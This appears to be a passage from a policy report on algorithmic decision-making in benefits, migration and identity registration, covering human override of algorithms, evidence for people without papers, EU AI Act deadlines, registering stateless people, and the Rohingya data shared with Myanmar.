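But people do not always defer to AI. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and other studies in which people often overrode the AI. Overriding the AI does not necessarily correct an error. One study in the review found that a defendant's race, age and employment predicted when judges would depart from the tool's advice. Another found that some judges did better than the algorithm, apparently by using information it did not have.

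The most encouraging evidence comes from *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection in which workers and an algorithm each corrected errors the other was prone to make. The algorithm made workers less likely to investigate Black children, especially those it scored as low risk. The workers prevented some of the extra scrutiny of Hispanic and low-income families that the algorithm would have caused.

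These findings are consistent if reviewers are useful mainly when they have information the model lacks and are free to act on it. A reviewer who meets the person, speaks their language and can phone a neighbour can add much more than an officer who sees only the software's age estimate and the photograph it was based on.

Even when the rules let staff override an algorithm, managers can stop them from doing so. Advisers in Polish job centres were allowed to override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. According to the European Union paper, the advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override it, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

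The design of a form can have a similar effect. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend which immigration cases staff should act on, and how. The campaign group Privacy International says in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK* that caseworkers must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that staff can accept or reject any recommendation and have no targets for either. Both accounts could be true, but a busy caseworker would still find it easier to accept, so the form should require a reason for either choice.

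*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including known errors in reviewers' training. These errors can also be used to test whether review works. Suppose a manager mixes 50 wrong recommendations with 50 right ones. A reviewer who accepts all 100 leaves the number of correct outcomes at 50, while one who rejects 40 of the wrong ones and 5 of the right ones raises it to 85.

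### Evidence other than papers

Caribou's brief *User Journey Through Humanitarian Identification Systems* explains that aid agencies already register people who have no documents by recording what they tell staff. When assessing needs, teams cross-check information by inspecting homes and interviewing neighbours. A trusted introducer, such as a teacher, midwife or community leader, can also vouch for the applicant. Each kind of evidence establishes something different and is open to a different kind of fraud.

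| Evidence | What it can support | Main fraud risk | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of residence, such as a home visit | The person lives there | A family shows a relative's home, or splits in two to claim twice | Unannounced second visits to a random sample |
| Community testimony | Name, family ties and length of stay | Neighbours help friends or shut out people they dislike | Separate interviews with several people, chosen by staff |
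| Trusted introducer | The person is who they say they are | The introducer sells endorsements | A record of who vouched for whom, with random audits |

None of these proves that someone has not already registered, which still takes a search for duplicates.

Spreading endorsements among many introducers limits the damage any one of them can do. If 100 introducers each vouch for 50 people and one is corrupt, at most 1 per cent of the 5,000 registrations are false. If one corrupt introducer vouches for 2,000 of them, the share could be 40 per cent. Applicants should also be able to choose their introducer, because someone with a monopoly can demand payment. *Aadhaar Failures* reports that a middleman asked Laxman Parhaiya for 120 rupees to link his Aadhaar number.

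There is little evidence on how well these checks work. Caribou gives no fraud or error rates for home visits or neighbour interviews. Kenya's experience suggests that relatives may record false family ties for harmless reasons, and that a procedure meant for people without papers can end up requiring papers, as the vetting there did. Some systems may also offer no alternative. An earlier edition of the US guidelines, explained in NIST's *A.9 Use of Trusted Referees*, let each identity provider decide whether to offer a trusted referee.

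Identity documents can also be fraudulent. Caribou describes OnlyFake, a website that produced convincing images of identity documents, and German activists who obtained a genuine passport with a photograph that blended two faces. An agency should therefore compare the error rates of documents and testimony in its own programme rather than assume that documents are safe.

### Contesting a record without papers

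A wrong record is harder to challenge than a missing one, because officials tend to believe the record. In India, a misspelt name kept Sanni Tuti's Aadhaar number from being linked to another database. Policy Circle cites an estimate that the authorities have cancelled 30 million ration cards after such linking failures. It says that when the authorities cancel cards in bulk, they treat a mismatch as evidence of fraud, and that no single agency takes responsibility for the result.

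A fair procedure begins with telling the person what the record contains, where it came from and whether software influenced the decision. Privacy International says that people subject to IPIC received no information about how the tool was used in their cases, so they could not challenge it.

The agency should then have to show why its record is right. It knows who entered the data and when, while a person without papers may have only their own account and their neighbours'. Someone other than the original decision-maker should hear the appeal and accept every kind of evidence that the agency accepts at enrolment. People should be able to appeal orally and in their own language.

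Benefits should continue during the appeal. If the person wins, the agency must also correct the copies it has sent to other databases and check that the person can now use the service. A Kenyan court's order to remove vetted people from the refugee database did not guarantee them an ID card. Someone who lacks permission to live in the country may be afraid to appeal to the authority that could deport them, so a legal aid office or charity should be able to file for them without disclosing their address.

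### Legal duties and their dates

The EU's AI Act sets requirements, such as human oversight, for systems it classes as high-risk. In July 2026 the EU postponed these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most of the uses discussed here. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way.

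The AI Act's *Annex III* lists the high-risk uses. Examples in the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* and *Essential Services* show how the Commission interprets the list.

| Use | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Assessing eligibility for essential public benefits | High-risk |
| Flagging benefit claims for a person to investigate | High-risk |
| Inferring an asylum seeker's origin from speech | High-risk |
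| Judging whether documents in an asylum claim are authentic | High-risk |
| Translating or transcribing asylum interviews neutrally | Exempt, as a preparatory task |
| Answering applicants' common questions by chatbot | Not high-risk |
| One-to-one biometric verification | Excluded from the entry on biometric identification |

Germany's dialect software, in use since 2017, could therefore have until August 2030 to comply. The exemption for translation is hard to justify, since a translation that changed "I" to "we" made an Afghan woman's asylum claim look inconsistent. One-to-one verification is also excluded, although people in India have gone home from ration shops without food after failing this kind of check. Another entry on the list might still cover a particular system.

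*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* (the AI Act) will require public authorities to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, but this duty has been postponed to December 2027. Organisations must already support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account the people on whom they use it. The Act's *Recital 60* states that governments must never use AI in migration to get around the Refugee Convention or to return people to danger. A recital only guides interpretation, but the Convention binds the states that have joined it.

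The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and it protects people whatever their nationality or immigration status. It gives them the right to see their data and have mistakes corrected, and it restricts decisions made solely by automated means. Exceptions apply, and these rights are of little use to someone who doesn't know a system has processed their data.

UN agencies, by contrast, have legal immunities, and Caribou says they are exempt from most data protection laws. Governments and companies that work with a UN agency do not automatically share its immunity. UNHCR has its own data protection policy, but a refugee cannot normally enforce it in a national court. An agency that wants people to trust its system should therefore let them appeal to a body independent of the office that runs the system, and agree in advance to follow that body's decisions.

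### When to refuse or stop a system

An agency should not start using a system if any of these conditions applies:

- Its output could decide a case in which a mistake is irreversible, such as a deportation.
- People without papers or a phone have tried the fallback and could not complete it.
- The test on the affected group was too small to rule out an error rate that the agency considers unacceptable.
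- The fraud that the system can prevent costs less than the harm and expense it will cause. In Jharkhand, fingerprint checks by themselves did not reduce leakage, so there was no saving to set against the exclusion.

The agency should suspend the system at any site where staff can no longer override it, where reviews regularly miss their deadline, or where random checks find more errors than the agreed limit. It should also suspend the system if the supplier changes the model and nobody has repeated the tests. The agency needs to set these conditions before launch, when it has less money and reputation at stake, and give somebody outside the project the power to enforce them.

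An agency can stop using a system even after relying on it for years. Polish job centres used their profiling system from 2014 to 2019, and GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and rights, describes the case as a successful human rights intervention. But an agency that has thrown away its old lists and retrained all its staff may be unable to serve anyone without the system. Agencies should therefore keep a working manual procedure and insist on a contract that lets them suspend the system without a penalty.

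## Whether to add missing people to registers and datasets

A fallback procedure helps people whom a system cannot assess, but it leaves them out of the register and the training data. Many governments and development agencies want to add them to both. Joining a register can help people obtain rights, but a hostile government can also use the register to find them. Adding people to training data is a separate decision, because developers can train a model on their data without anyone keeping a list of their names.

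### The case for inclusion

*Building Statelessness-Sensitive ID Systems* (World Bank, 2026) argues that registration can give stateless people access to services such as banking, mobile phones and schooling. This matters more as services move to a single digital ID, because people can no longer use a clinic card or a relative's papers instead. Registration can also supply legal proof for nationality claims, since most of them depend on where a child was born and who the parents are, and a birth record shows both. A government with no figures on stateless people will also struggle to plan or budget for them.

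Developers can also argue that data about a group can greatly improve a model's results for that group, as fine-tuning on displacement surveys did for the poverty model described earlier.

The World Bank's best evidence comes from Kenya's formerly stateless Shona community. In 2019 the government, the World Bank and UNHCR surveyed Shona households in urban areas and found that 53 per cent of the community lived below the national poverty line, compared with 36 per cent of all Kenyans. The government then announced plans to grant the Shona citizenship, and recognised their right to it in 2021. After that, 1,670 Shona people became citizens and received identity documents. A second survey followed in 2024.

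| Share of Shona people with | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A bank account | 9% | 35% |
| A mobile wallet | 52% | 97% |
| Health insurance | 4% | 11% |

The World Bank gives no comparison group, so some of this improvement, particularly in mobile wallets, might have happened anyway. The Shona also received nationality and documents together, so we cannot tell from the figures what registration alone would have achieved. A household survey drew policymakers' attention to their poverty, and such a survey does not require a permanent list of names.

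### The World Bank's advice

The World Bank accepts that new identity systems can make stateless people worse off. In some countries, officials now decide a person's nationality when they issue an ID, sometimes at birth. They may wrongly record a citizen as a foreigner, and a newborn's parents may not notice. A central database also makes stateless people easier to track. Some people have survived by borrowing papers or bribing officials, and a new system may expose them to prosecution. The World Bank suggests treating them leniently.

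Its ten recommendations begin with studying the country's laws and, where it is safe, interviewing stateless people before anyone designs the system. It advises governments to enrol people because they live in the country, without asking for proof of nationality, and to let officials enter "unknown" in the nationality field. It also says that cards and ID numbers should not reveal nationality, and that a database should record that someone is stateless only if this clearly benefits the person and strict limits on access protect the information.

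The World Bank recommends recording the reasons for refusing an application and having a second person review the refusal. Applicants may also need help from paralegals, who are trained community advisers. In Kenya, paralegals from the Nubian minority opened more than 1,200 cases in 18 months, and hundreds of people obtained documents.

Rwanda has adopted some of these ideas. Its 2023 law lets stateless people register based on testimony, and a separate law lets them apply for nationality. But Rwanda is also creating a dedicated registry of stateless people, which would be dangerous if a hostile government controlled it.

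Where statelessness is politically sensitive, the World Bank recommends presenting a project as "resident inclusion" and measuring the share of residents who can enrol in and use the system. A project could score 100 per cent on this measure without resolving anyone's nationality.

### Manby's objection

Manby argues that inclusion is the wrong measure because an entry in a new register does not settle whether someone is a national, and it can make their position worse.

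How much harm registration can do depends on the kind of identity system. A clinic card or ration card serves a single purpose, so nobody has to decide the holder's nationality. A central register of all residents avoids the cost of many separate cards, but it makes surveillance easier. If registration also gives access to benefits, people soon start treating it as proof of citizenship, which Manby says happened with Aadhaar in India.

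Most countries' registers record nationality or immigration status, so officials must classify anyone whose status is uncertain. Suppose a government enrols 10,000 people who have no proof of nationality. Officials record 7,000 as nationals and 3,000 as foreigners, but 1,000 of those 3,000 were entitled to nationality. The inclusion rate is 100 per cent, but 1,000 people who previously had no record now have an official one that wrongly lists them as foreigners.

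Recording people as "stateless" does not necessarily help either. Manby warns that the label can become a second-class status that children inherit, unless it comes with a guaranteed route to nationality.

Manby would instead resolve people's status through universal birth registration, legal help and independent appeals. Some people cannot prove a claim to any nationality, and for them the law has to change. Software can play a small part, for example by preventing officials from closing a file until they have recorded a reason and referred the applicant to legal help.

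Digital wallets can let people prove a single fact, such as their age, without revealing their nationality. They usually require a smartphone, although a Red Cross pilot in Kenya gave people without one a printed QR code for withdrawing cash. Manby cautions that governments may in practice restrict wallets to people whose legal status they already recognise.

The two sides partly agree. Manby contributed to the World Bank's guidance, which also calls for routes to nationality. They differ most over countries whose governments refuse to provide them. The World Bank would still build the register and keep nationality off the card. Manby's argument implies that separate cards for clinics and rations may be safer there. This seems right, because a later government can add a nationality field to the register.

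### What followed registration in four countries

Norway shows how registration can lead to nationality. Its population register records every resident's citizenship with a code. One code is for stateless people, and 1,626 residents had it at the start of 2024. Anyone recorded as stateless can apply for citizenship after three years of legal residence. Half become citizens within 3.5 years and 95 per cent within 7.5 years, according to the World Bank. The code helps because Norwegian law attaches a right to it. The three years do not begin until a stateless person has legal residence.

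Voice TV's *'ศึกษิษฏ์' โต้ข่าวปลอม ย้ำนโยบายยุติภาวะไร้รัฐไร้สัญชาติ* (2026) reports an assurance that Thailand's policy offers nationality only to 19 ethnic groups that officials surveyed and registered between 2005 and 2011. Anyone those officials missed appears to have no claim under it. Prachatai's *‘ใบถิ่นที่อยู่ถาวร’ เปลี่ยนชีวิต* (2026) reports that about 340,000 people are waiting for a decision on their status, and that the cabinet has extended the fast track once, to 30 June 2027.

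Myanmar has repeatedly registered its Rohingya minority without recognising them as citizens. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) describes household lists, temporary "white cards" that the government cancelled in 2015, and the National Verification Cards that replaced them. The current cards identify Rohingya as non-citizens, and many refuse them because they believe accepting one would weaken their claim to citizenship. Enrolling every Rohingya would include them all in the register, but it would also make the doubt about their nationality official.

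Even people registered as citizens may later lose their nationality. In 2013 the Dominican Republic's constitutional court retroactively stripped nationality from tens of thousands of people of Haitian descent. A law passed the next year restored it to some of those the state had registered as citizens, so their old records still had some value.

These cases support Manby's choice of measure, but Thailand shows the risk of staying off registers altogether, because people who do so may miss an unforeseeable chance to gain nationality.

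### People who cannot or will not enrol

*Biometric Digital-ID in Africa* (Sesan and Roberts, 2025), compiled for the African Digital Rights Network, brings together studies of ten national systems. Researchers applied 15 tests to each system, including whether it had adequate mechanisms to stop digital ID from shutting people out of services. Ethiopia passed that test in part, and the other nine countries failed it: Botswana, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Liberia, Malawi, Namibia, Senegal and Tunisia.

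The results are expert judgements of laws and institutions rather than counts of excluded people, and they are sometimes inconsistent. Sesan and Roberts praise Senegal's complaints procedures in their text but give them a failing mark in their table. The Democratic Republic of the Congo does not yet have a working digital ID, so its result is a judgement of plans. In Malawi, though, people have already lost access to mobile services and public programmes because the alternatives to the mandatory ID are weak.

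In Stuff's *Biometric IDs are being rolled out in Africa* (2026), Roberts discusses people who cannot enrol. Some have a disability or cannot read, and others cannot afford phone access, mobile data or electricity. Officials also turn away people whose citizenship they dispute. In Senegal, just over 90 per cent of people aged 15 and over have the biometric card, which they need for a phone number, a bank account, water and electricity. According to Stuff, more than a million do not have the card.

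Other people choose not to enrol. Roberts says that the authorities in Ethiopia and Sudan (Sudan was not in the study) target people by ethnic group, or guess it from their surnames, addresses and religion. A register can make all of these details easy to search.

People also cannot know how a register will be used in ten years. Botswana later required its identity card for registering a SIM card and voting. Roberts (2026), in *The problem with digital-IDs*, describes a pattern in which governments promise that an ID will be voluntary and then require it for banking, travel or health care. Kenyan Somalis who registered as refugees during a drought could not get a national ID years later because they were on the refugee register.

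Avoiding a register can therefore be reasonable even when harm is unlikely. Suppose an ID is worth $300 a year to a family, but enrolling adds a 1 per cent chance each year that the authorities will deport them. If the family puts the cost of deportation at $50,000, the expected loss is $500 a year, and they are better off without the ID. Yet 99 out of 100 such families who enrolled would come to no harm from it that year, so officials might think the fear irrational.

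The study does not estimate how many people refuse to enrol and how many are unable to. An agency needs these figures because a mobile enrolment team can help a family that lives far from an office but may frighten one that is hiding from the police. A family in hiding needs a service that doesn't require registration, or legal rules that bar the police from the aid register.

### The Rohingya data sent to Myanmar

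In 2018 UNHCR and the government of Bangladesh jointly registered Rohingya refugees who had fled Myanmar, collecting their family details, places of origin, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. Refugees over 12 received a Smart Card, which they needed to get food, health care and other aid.

Bangladesh also sent refugees' details to Myanmar's government so that it could decide who was eligible to return. By early 2021 Bangladesh had submitted at least 830,000 names. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had not drawn up the lists, but that the data in those sent from 2019 onwards, including thumbprint images, came from the joint registration.

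Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees. All but one said they had thought the registration was only for the card, services and a count of the population. The other said an officer had asked whether his data could be shared with Myanmar, but he was afraid he would not get the card if he refused. Refugees received a printed receipt in English, which only three of the 24 could read. One of them found that the box for consent to share his data with Myanmar was marked "yes", although nobody had asked him. Twenty-one of the refugees later learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return, and all of them went into hiding in other camps.

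UNHCR disputes this account. It said in June 2021 that staff had asked separately and expressly about sharing data with Myanmar, had counselled refugees in their own languages, and had confirmed each family's consent at least twice before taking a signature. Families who refused still received the same aid. UNHCR said the data would help establish where the refugees had lived and their right to return, which matters because most have no papers from Myanmar. It conceded to Human Rights Watch that a fuller explanation might have helped in some cases.

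The 24 refugees interviewed cannot represent more than 800,000 people, and most of the 24 were on a return list. But the accounts differ on facts that UNHCR could document. The refugees said they had signed no form, and UNHCR did not say how many people had refused. Publishing the number of refusals at each registration site would show whether people felt able to refuse.

People find it hard to answer even a well-explained question freely when the person asking also controls their access to food. UNHCR's handbook says staff should never directly link registration with signing up for return, because refugees may think their aid depends on signing up. UNHCR replied that this rule did not cover eligibility checks. It did several risk assessments, but not the full data protection assessment that Human Rights Watch says UNHCR's policy required.

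In 2021 UNHCR said its monitoring had found no harm to refugees from the data sharing, and Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to return. The danger remains, however, because Myanmar, where the army seized power in February 2021, still has the data. Withdrawing consent in Bangladesh would not delete that copy. Rahman, in *The UN’s refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, recalls warning in 2017 that such data could lead to people being returned against their will and would be almost impossible to get rid of.

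ABC News' *Myanmar says over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation* (2026) reports that Myanmar had checked 426,545 of the 828,824 people on the list by the end of July 2026. Myanmar accepted 308,797 as former residents, said it could not verify 113,507, and accused 4,241 of involvement in terrorism.

The list may support a claim to return for the 308,797 people, as UNHCR hoped, though Myanmar has accepted only that they used to live there. Myanmar's government could also cite its checks as evidence that the 113,507 never lived there. The 4,241 would clearly be in danger if they went back.

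### Improving a model without keeping a register

An agency can improve a model without creating a permanent list of people. Engineers need examples with the right answers to train the model, but they rarely need to know whose examples they were afterwards, whereas a register has to link each entry to one person for years. Removing names is not enough to make the examples anonymous, because anyone with another database could match a fingerprint, face or voice to a person.

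An agency could collect samples only from people who agree. Staff should ask for consent separately from any offer of aid, explain the risks in the person's language, and let people refuse or withdraw without losing anything. The measured error rate may be wrong, though, because volunteers may differ from people who refuse. Suppose 60 per cent of people agree, and the system makes errors on 4 per cent of them but would make errors on 10 per cent of those who refuse. The true error rate is 6.4 per cent, but testing more volunteers would only give a more precise estimate of the 4 per cent. To narrow the gap, the agency could give people who refuse to provide samples the option of a test that stores only whether the scan worked.

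For some tasks, averages over an area are enough. The poverty model learned from averages over squares with at least five surveyed households. This protects families' privacy better than a list of incomes, but the model cannot tell neighbours apart. In the Zambian camps described earlier, it would miss most of the differences in need. Averages over small groups also offer little privacy, since someone who knows four of five incomes can work out the fifth. Averages cannot be used to train a fingerprint matcher, which has to learn from individual prints.

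If the agency needs samples only for a test, it can delete them afterwards and keep the scores. The test is just as accurate, but later versions of the system are harder to compare with the one tested. Suppose an update cuts the error rate from 4 to 2 per cent by fixing errors on 2.5 per cent of people and introducing new ones on 0.5 per cent. Testing both versions on the same stored samples requires about 590 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Testing each version on new people requires 1,140 per version, as calculated earlier. As a compromise, the agency can set a deletion date, such as one year after the test. An expiry date for training data would also limit citizenship bias, because old records would not keep describing people as stateless after they gained a nationality, but deleting the data does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

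Speech recordings that people donate to improve a helpline could also be used to train software like Germany's, which checks asylum seekers' dialects. To reduce this risk, a community organisation could keep the recordings and let developers train models on its own computers, only for purposes its members have approved. These restrictions will probably mean fewer recordings, but most of the improvement in the African language benchmark came within the first 50 hours, so a community could set a modest limit and still get most of the benefit. The organisation should still check who is speaking, because if its leaders recruit mainly men from one town, the model may work poorly for women and people with other dialects.

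Speakers can also protect themselves by describing pictures instead of telling their life stories. The model will then be trained on fewer of the words callers use to talk about papers, illness or violence, so it may make more errors on real calls.

### What synthetic data can and cannot add

Software can generate synthetic data, such as invented faces, voices or household records, which seems to avoid the need to ask real people for personal information. This works when engineers already know what to change. They can add harsh sunlight to indoor photographs or telephone noise to clear recordings, although they still need some real examples to check the result. They can also invent applicants with one name, no birth certificate or no nationality to test whether an online form accepts them.

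But a synthetic data generator cannot supply facts that nobody has collected. In the camp where an agency gave every family a metal roof, a generator trained on village data would still associate metal roofs with richer families, and generating more records would not correct the mistake. Similarly, software trained without Rohingya speech has no information about how Rohingya callers pronounce their words.

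Generating more examples can also make a small sample look larger. In the earlier test, five errors in 50 cases gave a plausible error rate of roughly 4 to 21 per cent. If software turns those 50 cases into 5,000 similar ones, the usual formula gives a margin of less than one percentage point either side of 10 per cent, but the real uncertainty is the same because the agency still knows about only 50 people.
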